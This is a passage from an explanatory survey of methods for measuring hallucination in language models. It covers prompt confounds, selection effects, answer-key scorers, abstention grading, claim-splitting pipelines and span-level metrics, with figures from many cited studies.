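The prompt can also be faulty. Du and Hu illustrate false premises with the question "Why is CO₂ composed of oxygen?" Carbon dioxide does contain oxygen, so a model that explains the chemistry hasn't really hallucinated. One such question can add almost seven percentage points to the measured hallucination rate in a category of 15 prompts.

### Features that travel together

A prompt may provoke the intended error for a reason other than the one it was designed to test. Prompts about unfamiliar things tend to contain rare words, as in Korun's study of GPT-2, and prompts with more background tend to be longer. If errors become more common, the rare words or the extra length could be responsible.

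Jung and Gonen checked for one such problem by asking two people to rate how plausible and how specific invented names and rare real ones seemed. The invented scientific terms didn't differ significantly from the real ones on either measure. The invented entities, such as festivals and elections, were equally plausible but significantly less specific. A model might therefore treat "Octave of Florian" differently from a real holiday because the name is vaguer, rather than because the holiday doesn't exist.

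Ni, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions*, tried to separate such features by building mental-health questions from four elements: who the user is, the topic, the situation and the emotional tone. They drew a value for each element, had GPT-4o turn each combination into a question, and sent 2,075 of these questions to Llama 3.3. Human annotators found hallucinations in 6.5% of the replies. The rate was 10.9% for questions about medication and zero for the 98 administrative and legal questions.

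Ni and colleagues then paired prompts that had led to hallucinations with similar prompts that hadn't, balancing three elements and comparing the fourth. They found significant differences in the situations, but not in users' backgrounds, topics or tones. Among 76 pairs, the prompts that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words and a grade 12.7 reading level, compared with 17.1 words and grade 10.1 for the others.

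This is a useful warning about length, but it doesn't isolate length as the cause. Some situations came from real forum posts and others from lists the researchers had prepared, so length, difficulty and origin varied together. Matching after the fact can't fully separate their effects. In a crossed design, researchers would write a short and a long version of one situation in both plain and difficult language, and send all four to the model.

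### Wording that decides the result

The instructions around a question can affect the hallucination rate more than the question itself. Jung and Gonen found that six fairly small models hallucinated 16.2% of the time when asked whether an invented thing existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) found a much larger effect. Moon tested a proposal to discourage guessing by putting the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention t, a threshold between 0 and 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. Models that follow the rule should therefore abstain more often as t rises.

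The tests covered 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stakes by increasing t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed abstention, which fell by 0.8 percentage points.

A ceiling effect can explain only part of this. With the extra line, abstention was already at 93% when t was 0.5, so it had little room to grow, but without the line it had plenty of room and still fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose. Larger models may respond better to the threshold, since four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds in a case study that accompanied the original proposal.

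The added line names abstention as an option and also restricts the form of the reply. Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects, but results from other wordings suggest that naming the option probably matters more. A request to keep the reply short lowered abstention to 9%, while permission to abstain, with no threshold or format restriction, raised it to 55%.

When Moon told the models never to abstain, they got between 39% and 65% of the questions wrong. With the added line, they answered only about 9% of the questions, so their average error rate could not exceed that. If a researcher put such a line in a hallucination test's prompts for one category but not another, the test would show a large difference between the categories that came entirely from the instructions.

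One precaution is to vary the wording and check whether the result holds. *HACK* (2025) used 56 prompt variations and ran a small study on whether people found the prompts neutral.

### Two hundred invented bacteria

Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, gave 57 models the names of 200 bacteria that don't exist. There were four types of name, with 50 of each:

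- two English words ("Amber Field")
- two Latin-sounding words ("Solispira lumina")
- a real genus with an invented species ("Mycobacterium ferrum")
- an invented genus with a real species name ("Temporibacter coli")

The models only had to rate their knowledge of each bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive, or reply "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information. Any rating other than NA counted as a hallucination. The hallucination rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct, and was 33.6% across all replies.

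The rates fall sharply if "limited" doesn't count as a hallucination. On the project's website, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* reports that by this count the strongest models hallucinated on 0% to 0.5% of the names and the weakest on about 65%. Counting "limited" as a hallucination is debatable for a name like "Mycobacterium ferrum". A model that knows the genus well and claims limited knowledge of the species has wrongly implied that the species exists, but it hasn't made up any facts about it.

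The website also scores each model by giving 3 points for NA, 2 for limited, 1 for the middle rating and 0 for extensive, then averaging over all the names. This takes severity into account, but models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that claims limited knowledge of every name scores 2, and so does a model that rejects two-thirds of the names and claims extensive knowledge of the rest, though the second is surely more dangerous.

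Prompt wording affected the error rate here too, at least for weak models. Llama-3-8b-instruct wrongly claimed knowledge of 98% of the names with a short prompt and 97.5% with one that included an instruction to answer NA for unrecognized species. The figure dropped to 74% only when the prompt also defined each level of knowledge in detail.

The near-zero rates show that the best models of 2023 to 2025 could reject invented species when the prompt invited them to, but not that they would do so if a user simply asked how to grow *Solispira lumina*. Some of the success may also come from general caution, since gpt-5-nano answered NA for real species about twice as often as other models.

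### Prompts chosen because a model failed

Researchers often try out prompts and keep the ones that cause errors. This saves effort, but it inflates the measured error rate. For example, if a model fails at random on 30% of prompts, a researcher could try 100, keep the 30 that failed and report a failure rate of 100%. If the researcher ran those 30 again, about nine would fail.

Alansari and Luqman tested 17 models on 1,153 questions and dropped every question on which two or fewer models hallucinated, which left 327. They then wrote 500 more questions based on the kinds that had prompted hallucinations, without looking at the models' specific replies. They scored the same 17 models on all 827 questions. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of factual hallucination, at 25%, and the average was 58%.

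The effect of the filter is easy to estimate. On the 826 discarded questions, at most 2 of the 17 models hallucinated, so the average rate there was no more than 12%. If the 327 surviving questions had the 58% average of the final benchmark, the rate for the original 1,153 would have been at most

(327 × 0.58 + 826 × 0.12) / 1,153 ≈ 0.25.

The selection more than doubled the rate. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to be hard, as long as readers don't take 58% as the chance that a model will get an Arabic question wrong.

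Lee and colleagues go further by tailoring prompts to a single model. Each time the target model answers a question about a source text, an editing model uses the judge's score (0 to 100) and explanation to rewrite the question. After up to five rounds (ten for closed models), they keep the rewritten question that produced the worst answer. With Mistral-7B as the target, mean scores rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported additions and from 29 to 79 for reasoning errors.

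Part of that rise comes from prompts that can no longer be fully answered from the source. An expert checked 50 of the prompts and found that 43 were still answerable from the source, but 8 of those also asked for information beyond it, leaving 35 that were fully answerable.

Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts to four other models. The averages were similar, and each of the five models scored at least 80 on between 107 and 114 prompts, but which prompts these were varied by model. The correlation between any two models' scores on individual prompts was 0.04 to 0.19, and 20 prompts reached 80 for all five. A set of prompts that one model failed can therefore be hard for other models overall and still be a poor guide to which questions they will get wrong.

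### Checking that the output shows the intended error

In experimental psychology, a manipulation check tests whether an experiment changed what it was supposed to change. The equivalent for a controlled prompt is to have people read the output and confirm that it contains the intended error. They should choose from the full list of error types, plus "another error" and "no error", without seeing which category the researcher assigned to the prompt.

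In the invented test of 60 prompts, the scorer flagged 9 of the 15 answers to false-premise questions. Readers might find that six of the nine accept the premise, two correctly say that Norway never joined the European Union but give the wrong year for its second referendum, and one has no errors. The confirmed rate of the intended error would then be 6 out of 15, or 40%, rather than the 60% the scorer flagged. The readers also need to check the six answers the scorer passed, in case it missed an accepted premise.

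Published checks often don't go this far. Alansari and Luqman had people label the replies of all 17 models, but the main labels were factual and faithfulness hallucination. A made-up release date for the iPhone 9 would get the same label as a wrong date for a real phone, so the labels can't show that the false premise caused the error. Lee and colleagues came closer by having people review the judge's explanations for 20 cases of each type. The reviewers judged the explanation correct and complete in 18 of the reasoning errors and 19 of the unsupported additions.

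Checks on the prompts themselves are more common. For *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, annotators verified questions that they hadn't written. This can catch a question with a faulty premise, but it doesn't show how the model answered the valid questions. Learning that requires reading every reply, which means 60 replies in a test of 60 prompts.

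## Scoring short answers against an answer key

Many hallucination tests ask questions with short factual answers, because the researcher can write down the right answer in advance and have a program compare each reply with it. This is the easiest kind of automatic scoring, but it still marks replies incorrectly often enough to change a study's conclusions.

### One question through five scorers

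Suppose the question is "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the answer key has one entry, "Mary Shelley". Five common types of scorer could check the replies:

- Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to an entry in the key, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles.
- Token F1 gives credit for shared words. It is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the reply and the key entry.
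- Containment accepts any reply in which an entry from the key appears.
- A learned equivalence model estimates whether the reply and the key mean the same thing, based on examples that people have judged.
- An LLM judge reads the question, the key and the reply, and returns a verdict.

The table applies them to four invented replies. The first three result columns follow from the rules, but the last two show only expected results because they depend on the model.

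| Reply | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment | Learned model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley." | Accepts | 1.00 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Godwin." | Rejects | 0.40 | Rejects | Could go either way | Probably accepts |
| "I'm not sure, but perhaps Mary Shelley." | Rejects | 0.44 | Accepts | Probably accepts | Probably accepts |
| "Percy Shelley, the husband of Mary Shelley." | Rejects | 0.50 | Accepts | Could go either way | Rejects |

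Only the last reply is wrong. The reply naming Godwin is correct because that was the author's name when she began the novel, before she married. Exact match rejects the wrong reply but also rejects two correct ones, and it would reject "Mary Shelley wrote it". Token F1 ranks the wrong reply above two correct ones, so no pass mark can accept every correct reply and reject the wrong one. Containment accepts the wrong reply and rejects a correct one.

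The LLM judge does best here, but only if it can identify Godwin and Shelley as the same person and its instructions allow it to use that fact. How it scores the hedged reply also depends on its instructions.

### Strict and lenient errors

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured how often such errors occur. They sampled 998 answers from EVOUNA, a public collection of answers that five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave to trivia and search-engine questions. EVOUNA labels each answer correct or incorrect by whether it agrees with a key, and about half of the sampled answers were labelled correct.

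People then labelled 400 of the answers, made up of all 167 on which Feng and colleagues' new scorer disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges and 233 drawn at random from the rest. The analysis weighted the answers to correct for this oversampling of disagreements. Two annotators looked up the facts themselves without seeing the key, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. The other 16 were abstentions or impossible to decide.

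The strict error is how far below full marks a scorer rates correct answers on average, and the lenient error is the average score it gives incorrect answers. For a yes-or-no scorer, the strict error is the share of correct answers it rejects (1 minus specificity), and the lenient error is the share of incorrect answers it accepts (1 minus sensitivity).

| Scorer | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---|---|
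| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| BEM (learned equivalence model) | 0.153 | 0.395 |
| PEDANTS (learned equivalence model) | 0.164 | 0.318 |
| LLM judge, yes or no | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| LLM judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 |

If a model answered every question correctly in the style of these answers, exact match would put its hallucination rate at 82%. The learned models mostly make the opposite error, marking wrong answers as correct. BEM would put the hallucination rate of a model that was always wrong at only about 60%.

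Exact match did better in a pilot study by the same researchers, where it rejected 48 of 115 correct answers, or 42%. The pilot's prompt asked for only a concise answer, whereas EVOUNA has replies such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus," which probably explains much of the difference. If so, a researcher who scores by exact match could greatly lower the measured hallucination rate just by asking for shorter replies.

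### Errors in the key

Another problem is that an answer key can be out of date. The key lists Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, which it used to be, but the largest is now Columbus. The yes-or-no judge had to give the reply about Columbus a 0 because its instructions were to use only the evidence supplied, and the key was the only evidence it had.

About 30% of the answers that EVOUNA's labels mark as incorrect were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. The error rate among the sampled answers was 48% by the key-based labels and about 36% by the human labels.

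A better judge doesn't solve this problem if it has only the key. During development, Feng and colleagues found 26 answers that the key-based labels had wrongly marked as incorrect. LLM judges given only the key scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average, while judges also given relevant facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

The paper's own scorer, FactForm, therefore uses evidence from outside the key. A language model searches Wikipedia using only the question, so that the reply can't influence the evidence, and writes a short factual note. The judge then fills in a form that records whether the reply commits to one answer, how it relates to the key and whether the note supports it. A program converts the form into a score. A reply that matches the key normally earns full marks. Otherwise the score depends on the note, and if the note doesn't address a reply that differs from the key, the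 judge uses its own knowledge.

FactForm's strict error was 0.082, less than half that of the yes-or-no judge, but its lenient error was higher than the judge's, at 0.073. FactForm accepted one wrong answer because of a loosely worded note. A system answered 9 instead of 8 when asked which number on the Beaufort scale equates to a gale, but according to the note, gales span forces 8 and 9.

The evidence for FactForm is good, because Feng and colleagues fixed the test in advance and used questions that were not used in development. But its advantage may depend on the judge model, which was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the main results. With GPT-6.1 Terra, on the 285 answers that every LLM-based scorer graded, the average of the strict and lenient errors was 0.071 for FactForm and about 0.05 for the ordinary judges, a difference that could be due to chance. When a key is complete and up to date,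 simply matching answers against it may well be better.

### Errors that all point one way

Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers in the pilot. All 48 of its errors were correct answers it rejected, which made the models look worse than they were. Errors in both directions would have partly cancelled out. Feng and colleagues show that one-sided errors like these can reverse a practical decision.

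A model can output a probability that its answer is correct, but that probability is often unreliable, so developers compare several rules for using it. One rule uses the probability unchanged, while others adjust it using the model's record on questions that a scorer has already graded. Developers keep the rule with the lowest Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one).

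In one case, a model gave a correct answer with a stated confidence of 1.00, and an adjusted rule lowered this to 0.72. Because the answer was correct, the stated confidence has a squared error of 0 and the adjusted confidence has a squared error of 0.28² = 0.078, so the stated confidence is better. But exact match scored the answer 0 because its wording differed from the key. Measured against that score, the squared errors are 1 for the stated confidence and 0.72² = 0.518 for the adjusted confidence, so the adjusted confidence looks much better.

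In general, for two rules a and b, scoring errors change the difference between their Brier scores by

−2 × the average of (pₐ − p_b)(s − Y).

Here pₐ and p_b are the probabilities the two rules assign to an answer, s is the scorer's label, and Y is the true label. In the example, with the adjusted rule as a, the change is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56, which moves the difference from +0.078 to −0.482. A negative difference favours the adjusted rule. An answer contributes nothing to the difference if both rules assign it the same probability. Every correct answer that exact match rejects favours whichever rule assigned it the lower probability.

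On the pilot's 141 answers, the rules chosen with exact-match labels appeared to beat raw stated confidence by 0.239. Under human labels, they were worse by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). If a system showed users only answers with confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence, but only 8 more wrong ones.

The formula is exact, but the size of the effect is uncertain. On a new set of questions, the rule selected by exact match was again ahead by 0.121 when scored by exact match. It was again behind when scored by human labels, but only by 0.017, with an interval that includes zero.

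Likewise, if one model answers in full sentences and another in single words, exact match will give the second a lower hallucination rate even if their answers are equally accurate.

### ROUGE and the detectors it flatters

ROUGE is a word-overlap score designed for summaries. Researchers often use it to test hallucination detectors, which are programs meant to spot false answers without a key. They use ROUGE to label answers as correct or hallucinated, then check how well the detector predicts those labels. A common version, ROUGE-L, resembles token F1 but counts only shared words that appear in the same order. Researchers label an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3.

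This rule penalizes long replies. A reply of n words that contains all of a k-word key scores 2k / (n + k). With a one-word key, a reply of more than five words normally scores below 0.3, however accurate it is. *The Illusion of Progress* gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The key is "1813" and the reply is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reply has 12 words, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a key of "24 episodes" and passes.

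In the paper's human study, three annotators judged 200 answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, each flagged 96% of the hallucinations, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were hallucinations, compared with 74% for the judge. The paper describes ROUGE as having high precision in one passage, which contradicts these figures. The researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these percentages don't measure either method's general accuracy.

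The choice of labels can also change which detector looks best. The next table gives results for Mistral's answers to one set of questions, measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound answer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, LLM-judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
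| Answer length | Number of words or word pieces | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | Variety in the model's internal representations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | How much the meaning varies across repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length is the best detector in the table under ROUGE's labels, although it does not measure whether an answer is correct. It does well because ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinations. Semantic entropy moves from last place to first under the judge's labels.

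The paper describes perplexity's fall as 45.9%, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE figure, the fall is 31%. But for Llama, the other model tested, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored higher with the judge's labels on one of the three question sets. The judge's labels also contain errors, so the right-hand column is more accurate but not exact.

ROUGE can also misrepresent the effect of changing the prompt. On the same questions, it scored 7.8% of Mistral's answers as correct with a plain prompt and 20.9% when the prompt included five examples of short answers. The judge scored 39.0% and 35.8% as correct, respectively. Adding the examples therefore appears to reduce hallucination greatly when measured by ROUGE, but to increase it slightly when measured by the judge. The examples probably mainly made the answers shorter.

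### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

The scorers described so far sort replies into right and wrong, with no category for "I don't know." *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations. When given the five examples, Llama refused to answer 692 of 3,610 questions in the same set. Counting these refusals as hallucinations raised its hallucination rate from about 52% to 71%.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult short questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned the set, cut it to 1,000 questions and tested 2025 models without web search. Two of their results show how much the hallucination rate depends on which answers a researcher counts and what total they divide by.

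| Measure | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions attempted | 35.5% | 94.6% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all questions | 16% | 44% |
| Incorrect, as a share of attempted questions | 46% | 46% |
| Incorrect or not attempted, as a share of all questions | 81% | 49% |

Claude Opus 4 looks much better by the first of these error rates, equal by the second and much worse by the third. The first, the share of all questions answered falsely, estimates how likely the model is to give a false answer to a question of this kind. The second, the share of attempted questions answered falsely, estimates how likely an answer is to be false once the model has given one. The third counts an honest "I don't know" as a hallucination, so it really measures unhelpfulness.

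Each 46% rate covers only the questions that model chose to answer, and a cautious model can leave out the ones it finds hardest, so the equal rates don't mean that the two models know equally much. Whether a model answers can also depend on the prompt, as Moon's added line showed. Dividing by attempts also leaves little data in a small test. At Claude Opus 4's attempt rate, 60 questions would yield about 21 answers.

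SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempts that were correct. Claude Opus 4 scores 28.3 and GPT-5 scores 52.3. Most of that gap reflects how often each model answered, so the F-score is a poor substitute for a hallucination rate.

The scorer can also decline to judge an answer. Feng and colleagues tested four earlier LLM scorers and found that 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. Dropping such answers raises the measured hallucination rate if they are correct more often than the rest.

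### Deciding what counts as an attempt

Three-way grading works only if the scorer can recognize abstentions, and simple rules often fail to. Moon graded replies with both an open language model, using SimpleQA's grading instructions, and a deterministic rule. The rule counts a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "I don't know", and otherwise looks for an accepted answer anywhere in the reply. It would count "I'm not sure, but perhaps Mary Shelley" as an abstention and "*Frankenstein* is a famous novel. I don't know who wrote it" as a wrong answer.

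To compare the graders, Moon and a separate language model labelled the same 300 replies without seeing the grades, and Moon settled their differences. The LLM grader matched the final labels on 97.1% of the 240 replies drawn at random, and the rule matched them on 83.8%. The other 60 were replies on which the graders had disagreed. The LLM grader matched the final labels on 86.7% of these, and the rule on 10.0%.

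The choice of grader changed the outcome of two of the study's hypotheses. One predicted that models would answer more often when their stated confidence was above the prompt's threshold than when it was below. The LLM grader's results supported this, with a difference of 6 percentage points, but the rule's results showed a 3-point difference in the opposite direction.

The other hypothesis was that models decline too many questions they could have answered correctly, compared with a policy of declining those they rated themselves least likely to know. Only the rule's grades supported this. But most of the models rarely declared an abstention in the first sentence, so the rule found almost none, and the comparison was possible for only 4 of the 12 model versions. On those four, the excess was 17 percentage points with the rule and close to zero with the LLM grader. The result therefore depended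 on grading with the rule, which did worse than the LLM grader in the audit.

LLM graders also have trouble with abstentions. Haas and colleagues looked for weak points in SimpleQA's grading instructions by having a model grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, a setting that makes its output more random. They read the replies whose grades varied most. Some were correct but added extra information, and some gave a number close to the one in the key. Others left it unclear whether the model had attempted an answer. For example, asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number, while the answer in the key was seven.

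They made three main changes:

- The key now gives an acceptable range for most numbers, usually within about 1%, or 5% for very large ones. A question about the number of UN volunteers had the answer 8,282, and the new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still have to be exact.
- The grader considers only the part of the reply that answers the question. If the reply lists several candidates without settling on one, it counts as not attempted.
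- The instructions include more examples of evasive replies, all graded as not attempted.

They also corrected the answer key. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage because the questions were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. Adding the numeric ranges then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change to the model.

Grading the same replies more than once can reveal unclear instructions, and it takes little effort with 60 replies. But it would miss a consistent error, such as rejecting "Columbus" every time because the key is outdated.

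Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) started from these revised instructions for *KoSimpleQA*, a set of 938 questions about Korean culture, and found that the grader marked too many replies "not attempted". They reclassified irrelevant answers, garbled text and false refusals as incorrect. In a false refusal, the model invents a reason for not knowing. For example, one model said that no clear records exist of the first non-Italian to win a Puccini award, who was the soprano Sumi Jo. The change raised the grader's agreement with human experts on "incorrect" versus "not attempted" from 75% to 98%, though they checked this on only one model's replies.

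The reply about *Severance* would therefore probably count as an abstention under the English instructions and as an error under the Korean ones. Ko and colleagues' rule for false refusals is better for measuring hallucination, because "no records exist" is a factual claim and in such cases it is false. Garbled text is a failure, but it often asserts nothing, so a hallucination rate should leave it out or report it separately.

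The Korean instructions also contradict themselves. Under a new rule, a reply that expresses uncertainty but still speculates is incorrect. But in an example kept from the earlier version, a model says that Barack Obama's children are "either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia", and the reply is graded as not attempted. A grader can't follow both, so its verdicts on such replies may vary from one run to the next.

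## Scoring long answers against a source or retrieved evidence

A news article can be summarized well in thousands of ways, so no answer key can list them all. Scorers for long answers instead compare the answer with evidence, such as search results or a document supplied with the prompt. Qi and colleagues reviewed 74 automatic methods of evaluating hallucination and found that the methods typically collect evidence and then compare the answer with it. The main methods are an entailment model that checks each sentence, a pipeline that splits the answer into claims, and an LLM judge with a rubric.

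### Asking whether a source supports a sentence

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text supports another. To score a summary, a program pairs each sentence with passages from the source and flags any sentence that no passage seems to support. Suppose the source says "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday after a long debate" and the summary says "The council approved the bridge unanimously." The pair should get a low probability because the source doesn't support "unanimously," even though it doesn't contradict it.

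Entailment models can be very small, so they take little compute to run. Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, for example, has 110 million parameters. But they measure only faithfulness to the source, so they pass a summary that repeats the source's mistakes. They can also wrongly flag a sentence that combines facts from distant parts of the source, because no single passage supports all of it.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* tested six sets of metrics, including entailment models and a GPT-4 judge, on four datasets. On the two datasets with human labels, the GPT-4 judge averaged a weighted F1 of 0.74, where guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56. Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of one labelled dataset but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of the other. One of those two parts was also dialogue, so training on dialogue was not enough to ensure that Critic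 scored well on it.

Two other metrics labelled every answer in two of the sets as a hallucination. They still agreed with the better metrics on most answers, because most answers in those sets were hallucinated.

The study also had 37 models answer questions from the two datasets that have no human labels. Researchers can use those answers to check whether the metrics agree with one another, but not to determine which metric is right. For four of nine metrics, a model's size made no significant difference to scores on one of the two datasets. The Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their score on a metric that compares the answer's meaning with the source but raised their scores from Critic and GPT-4.

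### Splitting an answer into claims

A long sentence can be mostly right, so many scorers divide the answer into smaller pieces. A claim pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short claims.
2. A program looks for evidence about each claim, in the supplied source or through a search.
3. A model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. The program divides the number of unsupported claims by the number of claims it checked.

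Here is an invented answer about Marie Curie. It has one error, because she won the chemistry prize in 1911.

| Answer, one claim per sentence | The same answer, one claim per fact |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | She was born in Warsaw. She was born in 1867. |
| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel. | She shared a Nobel Prize in Physics. She shared it in 1903. She shared it with Pierre Curie. She shared it with Henri Becquerel. |
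| In 1910 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium and radium. | She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She won it in 1910. She won it for discovering polonium. She won it for discovering radium. |

The hallucination rate depends on how the answer is split into claims, even if the pipeline finds a good biography and checks every claim correctly. If each sentence counts as one claim, 1 of 3 claims is unsupported and the rate is 33%. If each fact counts as one claim, 1 of 10 is unsupported and the rate is 10%, although the answer and its error are the same.

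Splitting can also change the numerator, the number of false claims. "She won it for discovering radium" means little by itself, so many pipelines prompt the splitter to write claims that make sense alone. The splitter might then write "Marie Curie won the 1910 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium." If it adds the wrong date to both claims about discoveries, 3 of the 10 claims are false and the rate is 30%.

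Even when a pipeline fixes the form of a claim, claims can be counted in more than one way. *TriQua* (2026) stores each fact as a core statement with optional qualifiers, and it reports counts both with qualifiers as part of the fact and with each qualifier counted separately.

For this reason, Belikova and Rykov treat splitting as part of the detector. They note that converting claim verdicts back into sentence verdicts makes methods easier to compare. If a sentence counts as hallucinated when any of its claims fails, all three versions of the Curie example give 1 in 3. This loses some detail, because a sentence with one false fact counts the same as a sentence with four.

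The model that splits an answer into claims seems fairly accurate. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense.

Whether splitting an answer into claims improves the verdict depends on the scorer. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, ran detectors on four sets of summaries, scoring each summary both claim by claim and as a whole. The table gives the detectors' average balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%.

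| Scorer | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large (small specialist model) | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck-Roberta-L (small specialist model) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (small specialist model) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o (LLM judge) | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high (LLM judge) | 72.1% | 76.2% |

Splitting summaries into claims helped these three small models and hurt the two LLM judges, but three of the seven specialist models did slightly worse with claims. The judges used different prompts for claims and for summaries, and the table shows results from the better of two summary prompts, so the prompts may explain part of the gap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, also calls the evidence on splitting mixed.

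### Marking the exact words

Some scorers mark the wrong words instead of labelling claims. Researchers then compare the marked span with one that a person marked, and the score depends heavily on where that person started and stopped. Belikova and Rykov, for example, compared one prediction with annotations of characters, words, entities (such as names) and whole sentences, using the usual metric for each, and its score ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

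The last sentence of the Curie example shows how this can happen. Suppose a detector marks "1910". Three annotators who all understand the error might mark different spans:

| Annotator's span | Exact span F1 | Character F1 | Character IoU | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1910" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "In 1910" | 0 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| The whole sentence | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

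Exact span F1 requires identical boundaries. Character F1 is calculated like token F1, but with characters instead of words, so for "In 1910" it is 2 × 4 / (4 + 7) = 0.73. Character IoU divides the number of shared characters by the number that either span covers. Span Coverage F1, which Belikova and Rykov propose, gives full credit when the detector's span lies inside the annotator's. If the test scored whole sentences, the detector would also get full credit, because it found the right sentence.

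These differences in boundaries are common. Belikova and Rykov used 154 English examples that several people had annotated. Among pairs of annotations that differed, 22% had one set of spans inside the other. When they treated one annotator as the detector and a majority of the others as the reference, the average exact span F1 was 0.29, while character F1 was 0.65. A detector as good as these annotators would therefore score poorly on exact match.

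Span Coverage F1 avoids that problem but is easy to exploit. Marking a single character inside each annotated span gets a perfect score while covering only 3.1% of the annotated text. Belikova and Rykov recommend reporting it with a measure of overlap. A small test that only measures a hallucination rate can avoid the issue by scoring whole sentences or answers.

### What a list of claims leaves out

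A claim pipeline checks only the claims an answer contains. If medical advice leaves out a warning, there is no claim to check, so the omission can't raise the hallucination rate. The rate therefore favors short and cautious answers. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model could avoid hallucination entirely by copying the source.

The splitter may also drop part of the answer. It could shorten "The drug may reduce pain in some patients" to "The drug reduces pain", which turns a sound statement into an unsupported one. *DecMetrics* (2025) checks for lost content by merging the claims and using an entailment model to compare them with the original text. This can catch a missing qualification, but the entailment model makes mistakes too.

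A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) discusses a sentence about a couple's fight and breakup. If John, one of the couple, had decided to leave before the fight, the sentence is consistent with the facts but wrongly suggests that the fight caused the breakup. A pipeline that checks the fight and the breakup separately would pass both. *SoK* notes that splitting a text into claims can preserve what it states but lose what it implies.

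An answer can also mislead through the facts it selects. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gave a model all the facts from a news article along with a subset of them, and had it judge whether the subset would seriously mislead a reader. It found that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading. A similar comparison could supplement a claim pipeline when the source is available.

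Splitting can also cause false alarms, since a fragment may be too vague to verify. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests a fix that checks each fragment again with the full original claim as context. This provides the information needed to understand the fragment, but it can't supply a warning that the answer left out.

### Finding the right evidence

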